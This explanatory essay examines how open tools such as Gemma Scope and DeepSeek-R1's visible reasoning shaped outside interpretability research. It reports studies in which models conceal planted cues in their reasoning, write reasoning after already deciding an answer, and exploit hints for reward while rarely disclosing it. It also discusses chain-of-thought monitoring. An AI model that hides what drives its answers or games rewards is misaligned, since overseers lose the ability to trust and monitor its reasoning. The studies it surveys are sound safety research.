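The second release makes it harder to treat "the labs' topics" as a single category. If outsiders did more SAE research in 2026, they would be moving towards a method that Google DeepMind was studying less itself, even as it gave away tools for it. They might also be moving towards Anthropic, whose circuit-tracing research McDougall and colleagues give as one motive for the new tools. An analyst should therefore compare outsiders with each lab separately, since the same papers could move away from one lab's topics and towards another's.

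### Inertia or disagreement

Many researchers continued to publish on SAEs after March 2025, and free tools are one possible reason. A doctoral student who had learned to use Gemma Scope and written code for it would lose time by switching topics. The student might carry on even if they found the team's results convincing, especially with a thesis half finished. Gemma Scope 2 then made it easier to start the next SAE project.

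However, easy access to the tools can't explain all of the continued work. Linear probes take less compute than SAEs, and anyone with open weights can train them. A researcher who only wanted to save compute would have switched to probes after reading the team's results. People who design new kinds of SAE, such as Yao and colleagues, also have to train their own, although they can use ready-made ones for comparison. Any inertia among them would have to come from their skills and earlier commitments.

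The other possibility is that researchers considered the doubts and disagreed. Peng and colleagues, at Cornell and Berkeley, published the most developed argument for disagreeing in June 2025. They distinguish between acting on a concept the researcher has already named and discovering one the researcher hadn't thought of. Detecting harmful intent is a task of the first kind, as are the tests by Kantamneni, Wu and their colleagues. A linear probe suits such tasks because researchers can train it on labelled examples, while an SAE can only lose information when it reconstructs the activations.

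A probe is of little use to a researcher who doesn't know which concept to look for. Peng and colleagues give the example of asking which concepts predict whether people will engage with a news headline. An SAE can supply a long list of candidates, which the researcher can then test. In safety research, the same approach might reveal an unexpected concept that biases a model's answers.

The distinction fits Google DeepMind's experience, since the SAEs failed to detect harmful intent but revealed the unplanned difference in question marks. However, the five authors had a stake in the argument because they had published an SAE method for generating hypotheses in February 2025, before the team announced its change of priorities. Their reply shows that some outsiders kept working on SAEs for reasons they stated, but people who have built a method are also the most likely to find reasons to keep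 using it.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe handle unfamiliar prompts. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. He thought that if simple methods beat SAEs on a task, researchers should usually become less confident in interpretability as a whole rather than in SAEs alone.

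Nanda replied that safety researchers care about harmful intent, so a useful SAE should capture that concept. He would have accepted a slightly worse result, but the gap was large enough to suggest that the SAEs had missed the concept. This is a fair standard for a tool that researchers hope to use on practical safety problems. It doesn't settle whether SAEs are good for discovery, and Nanda agreed that most of their attractive uses involved discovery.

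Marks also suspected that Nanda put too much weight on discovery. He attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems. He thought most of the rest would come from cases where researchers know what is wrong but can't collect data that isolates it. His example was a classifier that guesses people's occupations from their biographies and relies partly on gender. He and his colleagues had found and removed the features connected with gender, without needing examples that separated gender from occupation. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and he accepted this as a reason to be less confident in the method on harder problems.

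Some researchers thought the field had overreacted. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga describes being told that SAEs don't work and calls this an overcorrection. Arthur Conmy, another of the Google DeepMind authors, thought SAEs were still underperforming relative to the effort people had put into them. The labs were also divided, with Anthropic and Google DeepMind staff on opposite sides, so outsiders who kept using SAEs could be following evidence, habit or the lab they found more persuasive.

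### Counting papers before and after March 2025

The period from March to December 2025 is unusually useful for separating these reasons, because Gemma Scope remained available on the same terms while opinion of SAEs worsened. A change in outsiders' use of SAEs would be hard to attribute to access. But nobody appears to have published a count of SAE papers before and after March 2025.

The closest source is *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, mostly from 2024 to 2026. It groups them by year, which puts papers from January and December 2025 together. It also dates each study by the version it cites, which may have come out long after the research. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, for example, gives a 2026 publication date for a paper on feature absorption, a flaw that Smith and colleagues were already discussing in March 2025.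 The survey's totals also depend partly on which studies its authors chose to include.

Keyword searches for papers also have problems. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that some searches for "mechanistic interpretability" returned many papers unrelated to neural networks, while a search of Web of Science, an index of academic publications, returned only 24 papers. "Sparse autoencoder" would also match older research on images. An analyst would have to check that each paper studied a language model and date it by its first version.

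The analyst would also need the total number of interpretability papers, because SAE papers could grow in number while their share fell. This might happen if newcomers who had learned on free tools took up SAE work while experienced researchers left it.

A more informative count would sort the papers by purpose. If outsiders followed the evidence, they should have done less work on using SAEs to detect or steer known concepts, and as much or more on using them to discover unknown ones. If they continued out of inertia, the amount of both kinds of work should have changed little. The analyst would have to allow several months for projects already under way.

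That comparison couldn't easily distinguish researchers who followed the evidence from those who followed Google DeepMind, because *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* appeared in February 2025, only weeks before the team announced its decision. But researchers who copied the lab might also take up the team's new topics, such as comparing models or studying test models trained to deceive, while those who gave up SAEs because of the evidence could have gone in many directions.

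The analyst could also test the influence of free tools by comparing SAE research across models. Other groups have published comparable suites, including Llama Scope in 2024 and Qwen-Scope in 2026. If convenience keeps people working on SAEs, their papers should cluster on models that have a suite, and SAE research on Qwen models should increase after Qwen-Scope's release. Researchers convinced of the method's promise would be more willing to train SAEs for models that lack them.

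Outsiders could download all three sizes of Gemma 2, but Google supplied SAEs for every layer of only the two smaller ones. If these tools influenced research, people tracing features through many layers should have favoured the smaller models more strongly than people using linear probes did. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, so that extra preference should have weakened after December 2025. Comparing the two groups would help to account for the greater compute needed to run a large model, which affects both methods.

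## DeepSeek-R1: reasoning text that outsiders could study

Gemma Scope made it cheaper for outsiders to study models they could already download. DeepSeek-R1 gave them a kind of model they could hardly study before, one trained to write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. For years, researchers had prompted ordinary chatbots to produce chains of thought, and they could read all of the text. But when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason this way, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning.

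OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says the company hid the model's reasoning from users because of user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the reasoning for behavior such as manipulating the user. Monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI didn't want to train the model to make its reasoning comply with company policies, and it didn't want users to see reasoning produced without that training. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, most of them at Mila and McGill University, complain that OpenAI's secrecy about the reasoning and the training method kept the wider research community from studying such models in depth.

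On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) published R1's weights under a standard open-source licence and let people train other models on R1's output. R1's programming interface also returned the chain of thought, according to the company's press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that it had trained to imitate R1, a process called distillation. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company said it hoped these models would help researchers understand the mechanisms behind long reasoning.

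R1's release in January 2025 gave outsiders both the reasoning text and the weights of a highly capable model, but some of them had already been reading such text for weeks, so the date is a less sharp dividing line than it looks. *Reasoning Revealed* describes a free preview of R1, limited to 50 messages a day, that displayed each reasoning step before DeepSeek had set a date for releasing the weights. Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both from 2024, also showed their reasoning. By April 2025 Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 did too, though its weights stayed closed.

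### What counts as faithful reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A model might pick an answer to a biology question because the user hinted at it, then write a page of sound-looking biology that leads to that answer and doesn't mention the hint. A person checking the page for bad motives would learn nothing. If the chain of thought is faithful, a company could catch a model planning something harmful by reading it.

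Researchers at universities and labs were studying the faithfulness of models' reasoning text long before R1. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models short after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer stops changing before the reasoning ends, the remaining sentences probably justify an answer the model had already reached. That justification can still be accurate, so the test is only weak evidence of unfaithfulness.

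Another test plants a cue and checks whether the model admits to following it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked general-knowledge questions from MMLU with and without a remark such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". They kept the cases in which the remark changed the model's answer to D, and had a second model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged this influence:

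faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue ÷ all answers changed to match the cue

R1 acknowledged the professor in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. The rate depended heavily on the cue. When a black square marked the suggested answer, R1 acknowledged it 25% of the time. When the user asked "Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero.

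Chua and Evans also tested QwQ and Gemini, and they seem to have posted a first version of their study days before DeepSeek released R1. R1 strengthened their results, but they had apparently already chosen their question.

### Studies that only read the text

Planted cues are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in responses to ordinary questions. In one example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have answered yes, but it answered no again, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

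They asked 15 models the questions in 4,834 such pairs, ten times each. A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model was much more accurate on one version than on the other and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no. R1 was unfaithful on 0.37% of pairs, or about 18. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking was unfaithful on two pairs, and GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, on 13.49%.

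R1 looks almost perfectly faithful in Arcuschin and colleagues' study but fails to mention the professor 41% of the time in Chua and Evans's. Much of the difference arises because Chua and Evans calculate their rate over only the answers that a cue changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues include every pair, even the great majority on which the model showed no sign of bias.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) planted six kinds of cue in 498 questions and tested 12 models, including R1. R1 acknowledged the cues 74.8% of the time, compared with 39% in an earlier Anthropic study that used the same six kinds. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that his judge accepted looser acknowledgements, and that the copy of R1 he used may have changed since the earlier study. He accessed the model through a commercial service instead of running it himself. A downloaded copy stays the same, but a hosted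 model can change without researchers noticing.

The choice of judge mattered too, though less than the choice of model. With the same judge, rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. On the same 10,276 changed answers, one classification method gave an average rate of 69.7% and another gave 82.6%. A ten-point difference between studies may therefore come entirely from the classification method rather than the models.

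None of these measurements requires handling the weights, and they can be cheap. Young paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 judge all 10,276 answers. Open weights still mattered indirectly, because they let any hosting company run R1 and return the full reasoning. Marjanović and colleagues also used such a host, so they could have continued even if DeepSeek had later hidden the reasoning on its own service, as OpenAI did with o1.

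### Studies that intervene

Reading a chain of thought can show that it leaves something out, but not which sentences affected the answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured these effects in a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters. They took 20 of its solutions to hard maths problems, went back to the start of each sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. If the final answers shifted when the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning, they counted the original sentence as important.

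In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began with the obvious approach, multiplying five digits by four to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In problems like this, sentences containing a plan or a reconsideration of an earlier step mattered more than sentences containing the arithmetic.

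This method uses text alone, but the researcher must restart the model partway through its reasoning. With about 144 sentences per solution, it could take nearly 290,000 continuations, which are much easier to run on a small downloaded model than through a paid interface. Bogdan and colleagues then used the weights to block the model from attending to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The two methods' results were only weakly correlated, at 0.20 on average, though the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) also used distilled versions of R1, altering their activations to change how they reason.

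A more recent study went inside the full model. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked whether R1 goes on writing as if undecided after it has settled on an answer. They tried to predict the final answer at successive points in the reasoning, in three ways:

- A probe read the model's activations. Ordinary linear probes did no better than chance, so the team used a design by Kantamneni and colleagues that combines information from many words.
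- They interrupted the model and forced it to answer.
- A second model read the text so far and reported whether it pointed to an answer.

On MMLU questions, the first two methods predicted the answer almost from the start, while the reader of the text could do so only later. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between how fast the probe and the reader improved, with zero meaning that the text kept pace with the activations. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond.

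*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect that reading a model's reasoning text will be most reliable for dangerous plans that take a lot of reasoning, and less reliable for simple ones. A language model passes each word through a fixed number of layers, so a calculation with more steps than the model has layers must go through the written text. Easy questions don't need written reasoning, so training could remove whatever reasoning the model writes for them.

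Much of the finding didn't depend on activations. Forced answers gave a similar contrast, 0.505 against 0.010, and a researcher could get them from any interface that can cut the reasoning short and report the probability of each answer. Access to the weights added independent evidence that the answer was already present inside the model.

Model size affected the result too. On MMLU, the probes could detect the answer earlier in the full R1 than in its distilled versions. A university group that could run only the smallest distilled version would have found reasoning that looked more necessary for reaching the answer, and might have concluded that relying on it to monitor a model was safer than it is for the large models people use.

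### Who moved first

The table lists the main studies in order. Anthropic's 2025 study, by Chen and colleagues, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as well as R1. Young reports that Claude acknowledged the cues in only 25% of cases.

| Date | Study | Researchers | Access to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | Anthropic | Text of prompted Claude models |
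| January 2025 | Chua and Evans | Outsiders | Text |
| March 2025 | Arcuschin and colleagues | Outsiders and Google DeepMind staff | Mostly text |
| First half of 2025 | Chen and colleagues | Anthropic | Text, and training experiments |
| April 2025 | Marjanović and colleagues | Outsiders | Text |
| June 2025 | Bogdan and colleagues | Outsiders and Google DeepMind staff | Text and weights |
| March 2026 | Young | Outsider | Text |
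| March 2026 | Boppana and colleagues | Harvard and the start-up Goodfire | Text and weights |

University researchers were publishing on faithfulness in the first half of 2023, before Anthropic's study that July. They included Turpin and colleagues, whose test Chua and Evans adapted. Outsiders were at least as quick as the labs to test reasoning models, and within about six months of R1's release both groups were publishing on how such models reason, sometimes in the same papers. Both the access explanation and the productivity explanation predict this. Outsiders could now read and alter the reasoning of a strong model, but reasoning models had also become the best at maths and science, so everyone had grounds to ask whether their reasoning could be trusted. Because both groups were already interested in faithfulness, this only partly resembles the earlier case in which agendas start out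 different and converge.

As with Pythia, lab staff are a poor comparison group for R1. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from competitors as well as universities, so R1 also gave Anthropic's researchers something new to study, and they used it. Subtracting the increase in lab staff's papers from the increase in outsiders' papers would therefore understate R1's effect on outsiders.

The comparison gets harder still after July 2025, when Korbak and colleagues published a list of questions for the whole field, such as which kinds of training make reasoning harder to monitor. The group included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and people from universities, non-profit groups and the UK AI Security Institute. Anyone who took up one of their questions would add to the overlap, as with the Gemma Scope team's list of problems. An analyst looking for R1's own effect would do best to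 concentrate on the six months before the list came out.

### Different questions about the same text

Outsiders went beyond repeating the labs' tests. Marjanović and colleagues examined 400 of R1's chains of thought and divided each into stages, from defining the problem to the final decision. They found that R1 often returns to an idea it has already checked, which they call rumination, and that its accuracy on a maths problem falls once the reasoning passes a certain length. They also compared its moral reasoning in English and Chinese, and tested how it responds to sentences that people find hard to parse. Some of their work was closer to the labs' concerns. For example, they found that R1 gave harmful answers more readily than DeepSeek's ordinary chat model.

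Linguists and cognitive scientists would naturally ask some of these questions, and nothing suggests that labs were prevented from asking them. In that respect, the study is a small example of academics and labs asking different questions about the same topic. It is only one study, though, and nobody seems to have measured how the two groups' questions about reasoning differ.

Outsiders still lacked the access to study some of the labs' questions, especially those about training. According to Young, Anthropic's study examined a model as reinforcement learning taught it to exploit planted hints for reward. The model's reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time. Chua and Evans, who were also interested in how training affects faithfulness, suspected that ordinary chat models are less faithful because developers reward answers that people like, and people prefer a confident explanation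 to one that admits following a hint. They couldn't get the developers' reward models, so they had GPT-4o score answers instead. GPT-4o scored the unfaithful ones higher, which supports the idea but doesn't show what happened in any real training run.

R1's weights don't solve this problem, because DeepSeek withheld the training data. According to its published method, DeepSeek also used a safety score in the last stage of training that covered the reasoning as well as the answer, which is the kind of pressure OpenAI said it wanted to avoid with o1. Outsiders who study whether R1 conceals harmful intentions are therefore studying a model that may have learned to make its reasoning look harmless.

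Korbak and colleagues think showing reasoning to the public could create the same pressure, since a company embarrassed by what users read might train the model to write more presentable reasoning. They made no recommendation for or against showing it. If their concern is justified, showing outsiders the reasoning could gradually make it less useful to study.

Researchers have since shifted their attention from whether reasoning is faithful to whether it is useful for monitoring. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a general-purpose model rate how readable the reasoning text is and how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. Outsiders can apply this method to R1, whose full reasoning text is visible, but not to a model that shows only a summary.

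### gpt-oss as a second test

OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning text, but in August 2025 it released the gpt-oss models with open weights and full reasoning text. By then outsiders could already read the reasoning of R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, so any shift in research topics after gpt-oss would have to come from something R1 and Qwen3 didn't offer.

In a later addition to their study, Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3 reasons much like R1 on maths problems, while gpt-oss follows a very different pattern. Young found, by a rough keyword count, that gpt-oss-120B mentioned the planted cue in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its final answers, so a researcher who saw only the answers would have had no sign that the model had noticed the cue. OpenAI has said that it kept policy training away from o1's reasoning. If it did the same for gpt-oss, comparing that model with R1 might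 show what such training does, although the models differ in many other ways.

The other possibility is R1's size. gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters, about a sixth as many as R1, so more groups have the hardware to record its activations. Boppana and colleagues studied both models at full size, and on GPQA Diamond the gap between the probe and the text was much wider for gpt-oss, at 0.227. If hardware had kept universities from white-box work on strong reasoning models, such work should have grown after gpt-oss was released in August 2025, mostly in groups that had previously used distilled models. Studies of the text alone make a good comparison, because gpt-oss changed little for them and Korbak and colleagues' July 2025 paper would have influenced both kinds of study.

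The analyst might find few papers to count. Among the 2026 papers in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* that used a single model family, under 1% chose gpt-oss, and safety research would make up a small part of those.
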